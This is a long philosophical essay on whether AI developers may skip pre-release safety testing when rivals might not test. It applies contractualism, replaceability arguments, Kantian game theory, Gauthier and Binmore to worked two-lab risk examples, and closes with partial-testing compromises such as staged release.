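### When rivals do not comply

Contractualists usually ask what would happen if people generally accepted a principle. This assumption makes a duty to test too easy to defend. In the prisoner's dilemma, both labs do better if both test than if both skip, so neither could object to a duty to test if both obeyed it. Lab A has a complaint only because Lab B may not obey, so a fair examination has to ask whether Lab A could reasonably reject a duty to test if Lab B skips.

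Lab A loses more by testing if Lab B skips testing, but Lab A's testing protects outsiders almost as much. Unless both models create the same danger, testing by Lab A lowers the chance that at least one model causes serious harm by 2.97 percentage points if Lab B tests and by 2.88 points if Lab B skips.

Scanlon's recent paper supports this answer by distinguishing two kinds of wrong. The first includes injury and deception, which people have reason to want each individual to avoid, whatever others do. The second includes pollution, where a single act may do only trivial harm but is wrong, on his account, because it violates an established rule that people need. Releasing an untested model belongs mainly to the first kind, because one release can do grave harm by itself. Lab A therefore cannot excuse it by pointing out that no rule against it is established.

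The details of testing are more like pollution control, since labs could reasonably settle on different methods, lengths and forms of reporting. Scanlon thinks that people who need a shared rule and do not have one must help establish it. They should make it known that they think a rule is needed and that they are willing to follow one, perhaps by following one publicly. A lab that tested its models thoroughly and told nobody would protect its own users but fail in its duty to help establish a shared rule.

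Scanlon does not say how much a person must sacrifice for such a rule. He discusses someone who often walks past a pond where children play unsupervised and has to keep rescuing them, perhaps because other passers-by do nothing. Whether or not this burden becomes great enough to end her duty, she can object to a principle that lets everyone else ignore easier solutions, such as a fence or a lifeguard. Lab A has a similar complaint against Lab B and against an industry that will not agree on common tests. But Lab A, unlike the passer-by, would create the danger itself, and if testing costs too much, it can avoid harming anyone by not releasing the model.

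### Contracts based on self-interest

Some other contract theories would treat the outsiders very differently. In the tradition that runs from Hobbes to David Gauthier, morality consists of the forms of cooperation that benefit self-interested people. Gerald Gaus does not require people to be selfish, but he holds that each person must have sufficient reason, by their own standards, to prefer a moral rule to no rule at all. Scanlon objects that other people's reasons then count for someone only if he happens to care about those people or their likely conduct affects him.

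The difference matters when two labs would both profit from skipping tests. On a purely self-interested theory, they could agree to skip them, and a hospital patient would have a say only if she could help or hinder the labs. She might have a little influence as a customer or voter, but under Scanlon's theory she needs none, because the labs must be able to justify their principle to her regardless.

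## Is it better to skip tests than to let a more careless rival win?

A developer might tell the hospital patient that it skips safety tests for her sake, because testing its model would let a more careless developer take the lead and put her in greater danger. In making this argument, the developer accepts that it must justify itself to the people at risk. It claims that they have more reason to want an untested model from a fairly careful developer than one from a reckless developer.

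The argument is strongest if the lead has lasting effects. The leading developer attracts customers, researchers and the attention of governments, and other companies copy its methods. A careful lab that falls behind may lose its influence over how the industry handles dangerous models, which is partly why Anthropic no longer promises to pause alone. If the next models can help build their successors, a short delay might decide permanently who leads. The argument would justify skipping tests if its factual claims were true, as would Green's fifth condition, which covers cases where holding back leads to worse harm.

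Unlike a lab that says its restraint changes nothing, a lab that makes this argument thinks its choice may decide the outcome, so it has to estimate how much that choice matters.

### When skipping lowers the total risk

Suppose Lab B is more careless than in the original two-lab case, and its model has a 10% chance of seriously harming outsiders. Lab A's model still has a 1% chance if tested and a 4% chance if not. Suppose also that only the leader's release can do harm.

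If Lab A skips its tests, Lab B has a 40% chance of taking the lead, and the total risk is 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 10%, or 6.4%. If Lab A tests and Lab B's chance of leading rises to 50%, the total risk is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10%, or 5.5%, so testing is safer here even though it helps the careless lab.

Skipping tests usually doesn't change who wins. In half of all cases, Lab A would lead whether or not it tested, so skipping only adds three percentage points of risk. In another 40%, Lab B leads either way. Skipping changes the winner only in the remaining 10% of cases, where it replaces Lab B's 10% risk with Lab A's 4%.

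If Lab A tests and Lab B has a probability q of leading, the total risk is 1% + 9% × q. This equals the 6.4% risk of skipping when q is 60%. Skipping is therefore safer only if eight weeks of testing would raise Lab B's chance of leading above 60%, which means lowering Lab A's chance by more than 20 percentage points.

The next table changes one risk at a time. In every row, Lab B's chance of leading is 40% if Lab A skips testing and 50% if Lab A tests.

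| | Total risk if Lab A skips | Total risk if Lab A tests | Skipping is safer if testing lifts Lab B's chance above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 6.4% | 5.5% | 60% |
| Lab B's risk is 5% | 4.4% | 3.0% | 85% |
| Lab B's risk is 20% | 10.4% | 10.5% | 49.5% |
| Lab A's untested risk is 2% | 5.2% | 5.5% | 46.7% |
| Lab A's untested risk is 7% | 8.2% | 5.5% | 80% |

Skipping tests is better for Lab A if its rival, Lab B, is extremely careless or if Lab A's tests would achieve little. If Lab B's model is no more dangerous than Lab A's *untested* model, skipping tests cannot lower the total risk, even if testing would make Lab B certain to win.

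The assumption that only the leader can do harm also favours skipping. If both labs release their models, the chance of at least one serious harm is 13.6% if Lab A skips testing and 10.9% if it tests, whoever comes first. These figures assume that the harms are independent and that Lab B's risk stays at 10%. Gwern raises a similar problem in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, asking people who want to race China what good it does to win and "then stand by while they catch up". A lab that wins by eight weeks delays the danger from its rival by eight weeks, unless it can use the lead to make the rival safer.

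### How self-interest affects the estimates

The lab that would profit from skipping tests usually makes these estimates itself. It knows little about its rival's tests and cannot observe what it would have lost by delaying eight weeks. It also has to guess, before running its own tests, how much they would reduce the risk. An error in any of these estimates can reverse the answer, and a lab that wants to release its model has a motive to err in favor of skipping.

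Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, describes such pressure first-hand in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to begin a very costly pause if it found that a model had crossed certain danger thresholds. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgments. He concludes that removing the commitment to pause makes honest reporting easier. That may be right about reports on Anthropic's own models, but under either policy, a company that loses sales whenever it waits has a motive to exaggerate its rivals' carelessness.

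William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years before resigning, proposes rules for people in this position in *Principles for the AGI Race* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly most things a human can. Saunders defines racing as doing something that would otherwise be bad for other people because it is better for the world that you win than that someone else does. He warns developers not to "race your own shadow" by assuming that a race is close without checking. A rival just behind the leader may have got there by copying it, and may be unable to overtake. He also wants people with no money or power at stake to take part in the decision, and doubts that those who have spent years building a system can think critically about its dangers.

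Saunders would allow an action that imposes significant risks on others only if the evidence of net benefit is overwhelming. He suggests that the benefits might have to be ten times the harms, to allow for mistakes in the calculation. Skipping tests in the two-lab case cannot meet that standard. It adds 1.8 percentage points of risk from Lab A's own model (0.6 × 3). Even if testing would make Lab B certain to lead, skipping would avert only 5.4 points (0.6 × 9), three times the risk it adds.

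A tenfold margin may be too strict, since honest developers who applied it might rarely act while others carried on. A developer could instead require itself to be 95% confident that skipping tests would do more good than harm, which would still take good evidence about its rival.

### Doing harm that someone else would do anyway

Philosophers have discussed similar defences outside AI. In a 1975 paper, Jonathan Glover considered a scientist who takes a job making chemical weapons because someone else would take it otherwise. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on the paper, explains that Glover accepts the consequentialist view that only an act's consequences matter. On this view, taking the job is not wrong if the scientist's choice makes no difference, but Glover thinks that people often overlook the difference they make.

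One cause is what he calls a size illusion. A donor who cannot end a famine may conclude that her money is useless, although it could save a life. Lab A could make the same mistake by concluding that its tests are useless because they will not make the whole industry safe. In the original two-lab case, the tests cut the chance of serious harm by almost three percentage points.

Glover also imagines 100 bandits who rob 100 villagers, each of whom has a plate of 100 beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice losing one bean, but every bandit leaves with 100 beans, a whole lunch. Glover concludes that when many small acts add up to a harm, each person is responsible for a share of it. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019), an earlier version of the notes, records the objection that a person's share of a harm such as Los Angeles smog may be too small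 to make their act wrong.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, rejects the method of dividing a harm by the number of people who contribute to it. He argues that we can't tell from a person's share what would have happened if that person had acted differently. He instead defends consequentialism by arguing that individual acts in such cases do make a difference, even if they appear not to.

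Nefsky's *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* examines why it might be wrong to contribute to a collective harm even when one person's act makes no difference. In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, 1,000 torturers each turn a dial by one notch. No single notch changes how the victim feels, but together they cause terrible pain. Each torturer may act wrongly by taking part in a group that does harm, or by failing to do a fair share to prevent it. Nefsky argues that neither explanation works unless the individual's act could play a significant part in bringing about the outcome. Otherwise, it is unclear why the act would count as part of the harm or as a share of the prevention.

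A lab that skips tests seldom needs such a subtle analysis, because its model can hurt people by itself. The puzzle matters more for the lab's effect on industry standards, since one lab among many might think its example makes no difference. Glover would look for what he calls spirals, in which an act has large effects because other people respond to it. For example, a political party that loses a few votes looks weaker, so more voters desert it.

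Skipping tests is harder to justify if Lab B responds by cutting its own. If that raises Lab B's risk from 10% to 12%, the total risk if Lab A skips is 7.2%, and skipping is safer only if testing would raise Lab B's chance of leading above about 69%. People in the experimental AI race did tend to choose Unsafe after their rivals had, but this is weak evidence of how companies behave.

### Replaceability and integrity

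Replaceability is the idea that only the difference between you and your replacement counts. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) gives the example of a charity doctor who saves ten lives a week. If she had turned down the job, someone else would have saved nine, so she adds one. MacAskill applies the same reasoning to harm, arguing that an altruist may have good reason to work for a petrochemical company and donate her salary, because another engineer would otherwise cause at least as much pollution.

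In his clearest cases, nobody ends up worse off than if the replacement had done the job. If the worker harms people the replacement would not have harmed, he requires that the harm be an unintended side effect and that she either do less harm than the replacement or achieve a much greater good. His historical example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately made them less efficient than another manager would have, and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews.

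A careful lab that stays in the race and tests its models resembles Schindler, because it holds its position and does less harm there. The comparison is weaker for a lab that skips tests to keep its position. If Lab A did this, it might still do less harm than Lab B would, but different people might suffer, and Lab A is much less certain to be replaced than MacAskill's job applicants are. Someone will almost certainly take a desirable job when it is vacant, whereas Lab A's decision to test changes the winner only one time in ten.

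MacAskill also discusses two examples from Bernard Williams, a critic of utilitarianism, the view that people should always produce the best overall results. George is deeply opposed to chemical weapons but can take a job making them. If he refuses, a more zealous person will take it. Jim can shoot one villager, or watch a captain shoot that villager and 19 others. Williams thought Jim should probably shoot, but objected that utilitarianism makes the decision look too easy. He thought integrity, meaning faithfulness to one's deepest commitments, gave George a strong reason to refuse.

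Lab A has a weaker justification for skipping tests than Jim has for his choice. If Jim refuses, the captain will certainly kill the villager, and everyone Jim endangers would have died anyway. Lab B, by contrast, may not win, and if it does, its model will probably hurt nobody.

A lab whose founders wanted to make AI safe is closer to George. MacAskill would reply that integrity can require distasteful work. Friedrich Engels took a job he hated in a capitalist firm to pay for Karl Marx's research. But Engels's job paid for the cause he believed in, whereas a lab that skips safety tests gives up some of the safety work it was competing to do. Integrity also cannot be the main reason to test, because it would give no reason to test to a company that never cared about safety.

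### Should safety-minded developers stay at the frontier?

In AI, people usually make this argument about the larger question of whether anyone worried about the dangers should build the most capable models at all. Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), explains why he left a grant-making organisation to help design the character of Anthropic's models. He accepts that Anthropic makes the race worse, but thinks it probably does more good than harm, because a leading company can set an example in evaluating danger, share credible evidence of it and support regulation. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He is less sure of this than he would like, and recognises that owning shares in the company could distort his judgment.

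Karnofsky also argues against slowing down alone. He believes some companies not far behind the leaders would treat another's pause as an opportunity, and he doubts a pause would alarm the public. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that one kind of risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks a company that stopped work in this situation would seem to be raising a false alarm.

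Some commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* were unconvinced. One argued that Anthropic treats the lack of political support for a pause as fixed, when its chief executive could help create that support by saying that a pause is possible and desirable. Another complained that few people had mentioned how much money the company's leaders stood to make when it went public. A defender replied that publishing risks and inviting outside evaluators were ways to prepare for regulation.

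*Against Racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and a co-author, questions whether racing benefits those who race. It argues that supporters of a race, especially one between powerful countries, underestimate its risks, overestimate what the winner gains and neglect the alternatives. Saunders likewise wants developers to try negotiation first, because it takes little effort compared with racing and cannot succeed if nobody attempts it.

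On internet forums where AI safety researchers meet, some participants refuse to weigh one developer's risk against another's. They think it is wrong to build something that could kill everyone, even if others are willing to do it. They compare this to a case where several people are planning to murder Bob, which doesn't permit you to murder him yourself by a method slightly less likely to succeed. They defend this rule partly by its results, since people who make exceptions for good causes often misjudge them. A contributor to *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a discussion on one of these forums, doubts that the public would be reassured to hear that a company had added only a little to a risk others were already imposing.

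Their opponents answer that Bob lives if nobody attacks him, whereas someone else may build dangerous AI whatever a careful company does. A surgeon may perform a risky operation on a dying patient, and few people think a country must give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. The first side replies that the surgeon needs the patient's consent, which no AI company has obtained from the public. That reply is strong, but it does not settle what to do if a company's withdrawal would leave everyone in greater danger. The two sides also disagree on the factual question of whether it would. Some participants think a leading company's decision to stop for ethical reasons would shock its rivals' staff and the public into taking the danger seriously.

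### A reason to race is not a reason to omit tests

Even if the defenders of staying at the frontier are right, they have not shown that a lab should skip safety tests. Carlsmith's case for Anthropic depends partly on the example the company sets by evaluating danger, and a company that skipped its evaluations would set the opposite example. Karnofsky is arguing against a pause much longer than eight weeks. He thinks Anthropic might have had to pause for years to protect its models from theft by state-backed hackers.

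An early proposal for such policies treated whether to keep building and whether to keep testing as separate questions. Karnofsky quotes advice he helped develop in 2023 with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Under this advice, a careful company could continue to build more powerful models if its rivals' work posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other ways to prevent that risk. The company would have to tell its board, employees and the authorities that its work was no longer safe, and continue "rigorous testing for dangerous capabilities". Karnofsky now thinks the advice's expectations of such tests were too high and would tone down its language about danger, but he doesn't suggest that competition is a reason to stop testing.

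A lab that believes it must win has a special reason to test, because the case for skipping tests depends on its own model being the safer one. Suppose Lab A's 4% risk combines an 80% chance that its model is sound and carries a 1% risk with a 20% chance that it has a serious flaw and carries a 16% risk (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 16% = 4%). If the model has the flaw, it is more dangerous than Lab B's, and the public would be better off if Lab B won. Lab A cannot tell which case it is in without testing.

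The argument therefore justifies skipping tests only in narrow circumstances. Running the tests must be what would make Lab A lose the lead, and there must be no quicker way to get the same information. Lab A must also have good evidence that its untested model is much safer than its rival's, and winning must actually prevent the rival from doing the harm. For example, a lab days from a decisive breakthrough and facing a known, reckless competitor might be right to postpone a test for some minor fault. It would find it harder to justify skipping tests for catastrophic dangers, because those tests bear directly on whether its victory would be safer.

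### If every developer thinks its rivals are careless

Suppose that Labs A and B are equally careful. Each model carries a 1% risk if tested and 4% if not, but each lab believes that the other's model carries a 10% risk. Each lab has an even chance of leading if both skip testing, and each correctly expects that if it alone tests, the other's chance will rise to 75%. Each lab estimates the total risk at 7% if it skips (0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 10%) and 7.75% if it tests (0.25 × 1% + 0.75 × 10%). Both therefore skip testing because they believe that doing so is safer for the public.

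The true risk is then 4%, but it would have been 1% if both labs had tested. Even if only one had tested, it would have been 3.25%. Both labs meant well and calculated correctly, and their only mistake was misjudging each other. Each may also take the other's quick release as proof that it was right about its rival. As Gwern observes, people who race to stay ahead can create the race they claimed they were trying to avoid.

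If two labs each justify skipping tests by saying the other is more careless, at least one of them is wrong, even if both are sincere. In a forum discussion of *When AI Builds Itself*, one participant notes that Anthropic can justify its conduct by supposing that it has better alignment techniques than its competitors and cares more about the problem. The participant thinks Anthropic currently has good reasons to suppose this. But people who found or join a safety-minded company often do so because they distrust the others, so their confidence in their own company is weak evidence that it is more careful unless outsiders can compare the companies' tests.

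Glover saw a related danger in his own view. If people believed they could do apparently wrong things whenever it made no difference, they would invent reasons to think it made none. Pomona College describes a possible remedy, "esoteric morality", in which only a few people know about the exception. An AI developer could hardly keep such an exception secret, because its rivals see when it releases its models and the people at risk are entitled to an explanation. Once an exception for careful labs is public, nearly every lab can use it, because few consider themselves careless.

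## Can moral reasoning make mutual testing the rational choice?

Two labs that decide independently may both skip their tests, even when both would earn more if both tested. Several economists and philosophers have argued that people who reason morally, or just reason better, would avoid this outcome. If they are right, Lab A need not choose between ethics and its own interests. Critics answer that they have replaced the prisoner's dilemma with an easier game.

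### What if we all did it?

In standard game theory, a player asks what would happen if she alone changed her choice. In *A theory of cooperation with an application to market socialism*, Roemer (2017) proposes that players instead ask which action they would like everyone to take, which he calls Kantian reasoning. In the two-lab prisoner's dilemma, a Kantian Lab A compares only the outcomes in which both labs make the same choice. Each gets 3 if both test and 2 if both skip, so Lab A tests.

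Lab A can reason this way without caring about Lab B, because it asks which joint action would be best for itself. Roemer compares this to two people who build a house together because each needs shelter. He proves that in symmetric games where each player always gains, or always loses, when the others do more of something, Kantian players reach an outcome that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off.

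Kantian labs would not always run every test. If a lab that skips testing while the other tests gets 6 instead of 4, and both labs test with probability p, each lab's expected payoff is 2 + 3p − 2p², which is highest when p is 3/4. Each lab would then skip a quarter of its tests, because sometimes being the only one to skip raises its average payoff from 3 to 3.125. The calculation does not include the people endangered by untested models.

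Roemer accepts that the ordinary best reply is rational in a truly one-off game. He thinks Kantian reasoning makes sense where players share an interest and have reason, from experience or custom, to trust one another. Some people, whom he calls conditional Kantians, cooperate only if enough others do.

It is also unclear what counts as acting alike when players differ. Eight weeks of testing might lose a rich lab a few sales but put a poor one out of business. Grillo (2026) treats actions as alike if together they divide the gains from cooperation equally or proportionally. Under that definition, a poor lab might run shorter tests than a rich one. This could be fair between the labs, but it would leave the public less protected from the poor lab's model.

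### How moral must a lab be?

Real people are rarely wholly selfish or wholly Kantian. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, describe a player who is partly each. If x is the player's own action, y is the other player's and π is the payoff, the player maximises

(1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x).

The first term contains the payoff the player actually gets. The second contains what it would get if the other player acted likewise. The weight κ, which runs from 0 to 1, is the player's degree of morality. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, Lab A values its options as follows:

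| | Lab B tests | Lab B skips |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A tests | 3(1 − κ) + 3κ = 3 | 1(1 − κ) + 3κ = 1 + 2κ |
| Lab A skips | 4(1 − κ) + 2κ = 4 − 2κ | 2(1 − κ) + 2κ = 2 |

If Lab B tests, Lab A prefers to test when 3 > 4 − 2κ. If Lab B skips, Lab A prefers to test when 1 + 2κ > 2. Both conditions hold when κ > 1/2, so a lab that gives more weight to the moral question than to its actual payoff tests regardless of what its rival does.

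The two conditions give the same threshold because testing lowers Lab A's payoff by exactly 1 in either case. With other payoffs, the thresholds can differ, leaving a range between them. In an example from Alger and Weibull with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 2, players always defect if κ is at most 1/4 and always cooperate if it is at least 2/3. Between those values, they choose at random, cooperating more often as κ rises.

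This kind of morality can lead to a different choice than altruism in the assurance game. Suppose Lab B skips its tests, and Lab A cares as much about Lab B's profits as about its own. The labs would get 3.5 in total if Lab A tested and 4 if it skipped, so Lab A would skip. If Lab A instead had a κ above 1/2, it would test.

Alger and Weibull also ask which degree of morality would survive evolution if players could not see one another's preferences. They find that the stable κ equals the degree to which players tend to meet others of their own type. That degree is 0 when people meet at random and 1/2 between siblings, which would put siblings exactly on the threshold in the two-lab dilemma. This result may explain why some people are partly moral, but it gives a manager with a κ of 0.3 no reason to raise it.

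Studtmann and Gouri Suresh (2020), in *Universalizing and the we*, think that a moral agent must be able to choose whether to universalise. In their model, a player who universalises receives a "psychic" payoff equal to what she would get if both players did as she does. Her material payoff still depends on what the other player does. If Lab A universalises and tests while Lab B skips, Lab A's material payoff is 1 but its psychic payoff is 3. If Lab A universalises and skips while Lab B tests, its material payoff is 4 but its psychic payoff is 2. Studtmann and Gouri Suresh compare the first case to forgiveness and the second to guilt.

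A lab in this model chooses between universalised testing, which it values at 3 whatever its rival does, and ordinary skipping, which is worth 4 if the rival tests and 2 if it does not. The two are equally good when the rival tests half the time. Studtmann and Gouri Suresh hold that the same moral rule must apply to both labs, so each tests with probability 1/2. Each then earns 2.5 on average, more than the 2 from mutual skipping but less than the 3 from mutual testing. The chance that at least one AI model causes serious harm is about 4.9%, compared with 2% if both labs always test.

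They see it as a strength of their model that players cooperate more when the stakes are high and less when temptation is strong. But the formula includes only the players' own stakes, so the labs would still skip half their tests even if the harm to outsiders were a thousand times greater.

### Cooperating only with cooperators

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to show in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that cooperation can be rational for self-interested people. His constrained maximiser cooperates with people who are disposed to cooperate and otherwise pursues her own advantage. MacIntosh explains in *Two Gauthiers?* that Gauthier thinks it is rational to acquire this disposition because it brings the highest practically attainable utility in dealings with similar people. Two labs with the disposition would test and get 3 each. A lab known to skip testing would get only 2, because no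 constrained maximiser would test when dealing with it.

This works only if labs can recognise one another's dispositions. Suppose half of all labs are constrained maximisers and the rest always skip. When two constrained maximisers meet, they recognise each other and test 60% of the time, and otherwise both skip. If skippers never fool constrained maximisers into testing, constrained maximisers average 2.3 and skippers average 2. If skippers fool them 20% of the time, both types average 2.2. Above that rate, skippers do better.

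Gauthier criticises the idea that rational players must always make best replies in later work, including *How I learned to stop worrying and love the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015). According to van Basshuysen's *Book review* (2017), Gauthier holds that players in a potentially cooperative setting should aim for an outcome that nobody can improve on without making someone worse off, and should choose an equilibrium that meets this standard if there is one. Van Basshuysen objects that this rule fails in the game of chicken. In the two-lab version, the rule would have one lab test and the other skip testing, but would not determine which lab does which. Mutual testing would be a better compromise, but the rule excludes it because it is not an equilibrium.

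In the 1980s, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made another argument, which he called "superrationality". If two players are equally rational and face the same problem, they should expect to reach the same answer. Either both will test or both will skip testing, and both players prefer mutual testing.

A version of this argument can work even if the labs are not identical. Suppose Lab B makes the same choice as Lab A with probability s, whether Lab A tests or skips. Lab A then expects a payoff of 3s + 1(1 − s), or 1 + 2s, from testing, and 2s + 4(1 − s), or 4 − 2s, from skipping. Testing is better if s is greater than 3/4. That condition is hard to meet for companies with different finances and managers, but less so if they hire from the same small group of people and watch the same competitors.

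The usual reply is that Lab A's choice does not *cause* Lab B's. Even if Lab A's decision to test is good evidence that Lab B will test, Lab A gains 1 by skipping, whether or not Lab B tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the dispute to two theories of rational choice. Evidential decision theory counts what an act indicates about the world, while causal decision theory counts only what the act brings about. Both theories still have defenders. Even on the evidential theory, the argument gives Lab A no reason to test once it has learned that Lab B skipped.

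### Do these arguments change the game?

The economist Ken Binmore thinks all such attempts to justify cooperation in a one-off prisoner's dilemma fail. In *Why all the fuss?* (Binmore, 2015), he recalls his mother asking what would happen if everybody behaved as badly as he did. His silent answer was "I am not everybody; I am just me". He sees no reason to care what would happen if others acted as he does when his conduct will not change theirs.

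Part of the objection is that these arguments change the game. If the payoffs already include everything a player cares about, a player who gets more by skipping whatever the other does has no reason to test. Van Basshuysen raises this objection to the claim that rational players must choose alike, since that claim removes two of the four possible outcomes. The objection also applies to Alger and Weibull's formula. With κ at 3/4, if Lab B tests, Lab A values testing at 3 and skipping at 2.5. If Lab B skips, Lab A values testing at 2.5 and skipping at 2. Lab A therefore prefers testing in both cases, whereas a player in a prisoner's dilemma would prefer skipping in both.

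Alger and Weibull can accept Binmore's point. They separate the payoffs that determine evolutionary success from the preferences that guide people's choices, and only the payoffs have to form a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs in the two-lab case are likewise commercial results, and managers may care about other things. Binmore's point is then a useful warning that a prisoner's dilemma in profits may not be one for the managers. Roemer can reply that he accepts the standard analysis of a truly one-off game and disputes only how often people play one.

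Binmore argues, against Gauthier, that people cannot reliably see one another's dispositions. In *Why do people cooperate?* (Binmore, 2006), he calls the assumption that they can the Transparent Disposition Fallacy and points out that newspapers are full of successful deceit. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that firms may be more transparent than individuals because they may have to deliberate publicly before acting. AI developers publish safety policies, but they usually decide on releases in private.

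Binmore explains cooperation by repeated play instead. He reports that slightly more than half of people cooperate in their first laboratory prisoner's dilemma, perhaps because it resembles everyday situations in which others can punish cheats. In experiments where people could contribute to a shared fund, about 90% gave nothing by the end. Binmore takes this as evidence that people learn to play the actual game. But conditional Kantians would also stop contributing once they discovered that others were not, so the decline does not show which account is right.

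### How far this is from Kant

Alger and Weibull present the moral part of their formula as an application of Kant's categorical imperative. Like Kant, they imagine everyone acting alike. But Kant asked whether a person can will a maxim as a universal law without contradiction, and did not base duty on a better joint payoff.

The difference affects the verdict when both labs would profit from skipping tests together. In the earlier variant where each lab gets 3.5 if both skip, a player who asks what would happen if both acted alike will skip, since each gets only 3 if both test. Kant's test gives the same verdict as before, because the managers still depend on other companies' care and outsiders are still ends in themselves.

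Roemer's players also compare acts, whereas Kant examined the reasons for them. A lab that skips testing to gain a lead acts on a different maxim from one that skips it to avoid bankruptcy, but the payoffs do not reflect this difference.

The next table applies the four approaches to a single model release when the tests guard against serious harm. "Kantian economics" means Roemer's reasoning, or Alger and Weibull's with κ = 1. According to Kant and the contractualists, a lab can also meet its duty by not releasing the model.

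| Game | Self-interested play | Kantian economics | Kant's own test | Contractualism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Skip | Test | Test | Test |
| Assurance game | Test if the rival is at least two-thirds likely to | Test | Test | Test |
| Chicken | Do the opposite of the rival | Test | Test | Test |
| Both labs gain from mutual skipping | Skip | Skip | Test | Test |

The entries for Kant are less certain when a rival has actually skipped testing. The entries for contractualism are less certain when a lab is close to ruin and the risk to each person is tiny.

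Concern for outsiders can make testing the best choice without any universalising. Suppose Lab A subtracts from its payoff the expected harm that its own model does to outsiders. At the earlier figure of 100 units for each harmful release, that harm is 1 unit if Lab A tests and 4 if it skips. If Lab B tests, Lab A then gets 2 by testing and 0 by skipping. If Lab B skips, Lab A gets 0 by testing and −2 by skipping. Lab A does better by testing in both cases. Binmore could accept this result, because a lab that cares about outsiders is not in a prisoner's dilemma.

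### Pledges that lapse when rivals skip

A developer can commit to conditional cooperation by publicly pledging to test as long as its rivals do. This works best in the assurance game, where a lab already wants to test if its rival does. If Lab A finishes first and proves that it has tested, Lab B's best reply is to test as well. Lab A can foresee this, so it has no reason to skip testing.

In a single prisoner's dilemma, Lab B would still gain by skipping after seeing Lab A test, so its pledge to test is believable only if it values future cooperation enough or really has the disposition that Gauthier describes. In chicken, Lab A's threat to stop testing if Lab B skips is not credible either, because Lab A would then get 1 by testing and 0 by skipping.

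A pledge of this kind is conditional cooperation only if a lab can't abandon it on mere suspicion that its rival has skipped testing. The pledge must also specify what the labs do first. If Labs A and B each promise only to do what the other does, they keep their promises whether both test or both skip. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that such a pair of strategies doesn't determine which outcome will occur. A lab can avoid the problem by testing until it has evidence that its rival has skipped.

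OpenAI's clause on rivals, which covers safeguards rather than tests, starts from this cautious position. Anthropic's promises to delay, by contrast, depend on evidence about its competitors. If two labs each waited for evidence of the other's care before committing to anything, both could wait indefinitely.

Conditional cooperators also need to know whom they are dealing with. *Evolutionary stability of Kantian optimization* finds that Kantian players have an advantage over ordinary ones if they can identify their opponents, and that evolution otherwise favours ordinary players. Nobody can inspect a company's disposition directly, but outside evaluators could confirm that it tested a particular model, or a sufficiently similar version, before release. Labs would also need to publish when their pledges would lapse and how they would resume testing. A lab that learned a rival suspected it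 of skipping tests could then produce evidence before the rival acted on that suspicion.

Without such evidence, one mistake can undo a long period of cooperation. Suppose both labs follow tit for tat, testing at first and then copying the other's last move. Lab B tests a model but publishes nothing, and Lab A wrongly concludes that Lab B skipped. Lab A skips testing its next release, Lab B copies it one release later, and they keep taking turns skipping. A second mistake might restore cooperation or leave both skipping. Even if mistakes are rare, the four combinations of testing and skipping become equally common in the long run. Each lab's average payoff falls from 3 to 2.5, and the average chance of serious harm from each pair of releases rises from about 2% to about 4.9%.

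More forgiving labs do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Per Molander's formula for how often to cooperate after an apparent defection. It allows as much forgiveness as possible without giving less generous players an advantage. With the two-lab payoffs, a lab should cooperate after half of its rival's apparent defections. Rather than choose at random whether to test, a lab could keep testing while it asked its rival for evidence, and treat the pledge as broken only if the rival had none.

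Forgiveness matters more as the number of labs grows. If ten labs each pledge to test only while all the others do, a single false rumour that one lab has skipped testing can end the arrangement. If another lab believes the rumour and skips, the other labs then have a real reason to stop testing too. If each lab instead pledges to test while at least seven of the other nine do, one such rumour would not give any lab a reason to stop, although two labs could then skip without causing the rest to stop.

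## What does a developer owe when testing alone would put it behind?

A lab that cannot count on its rivals to test can still choose something between eight weeks of testing and none. It can test for the most serious dangers first, release the model in stages, publish a list of the tests it skipped, bring in outside testers, or share testing with other labs. It can also push for testing rules that apply to every lab, so that testing no longer puts it at a disadvantage.

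### Between full testing and none

Testing for the gravest dangers first is the most promising compromise. Suppose three weeks of such tests would cut the risk of serious harm from Lab A's model from 4% to 1.5%, and five more weeks would cut it to 1%. Lab A would get five-sixths of the protection for three-eighths of the delay, and even the small lab with six weeks' cash could afford the three weeks. Both Kant's will test and contractualism could permit releasing the model after three weeks if the postponed tests were for faults that cause modest losses. If they were for faults that could kill, the extra half a percentage point of risk would still fall on people who gain nothing from an early release. The gravest dangers may also take the longest to test for, so a hurried lab will be tempted to run the quick tests instead.

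In a staged release, a developer lets a small group use a model first and widens access as evidence comes in. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 this way in 2019, publishing larger versions over about nine months. The first users can agree to the risk if the lab tells them what it has not tested. Staging works well against faults whose harm grows with the number of users, such as bad medical advice. It does little if one user could build a weapon with the model, or if the model might escape the lab's control. A lab also cannot take back a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, once it has published them.

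A public list of omitted tests lets customers decide for themselves whether to accept the risk, as Kant's Formula of Humanity requires, but a patient whose hospital uses the system cannot avoid the risk just by knowing about it. Attackers might also use the list to find weaknesses, which is a reason to give the details to a regulator and a summary to the public.

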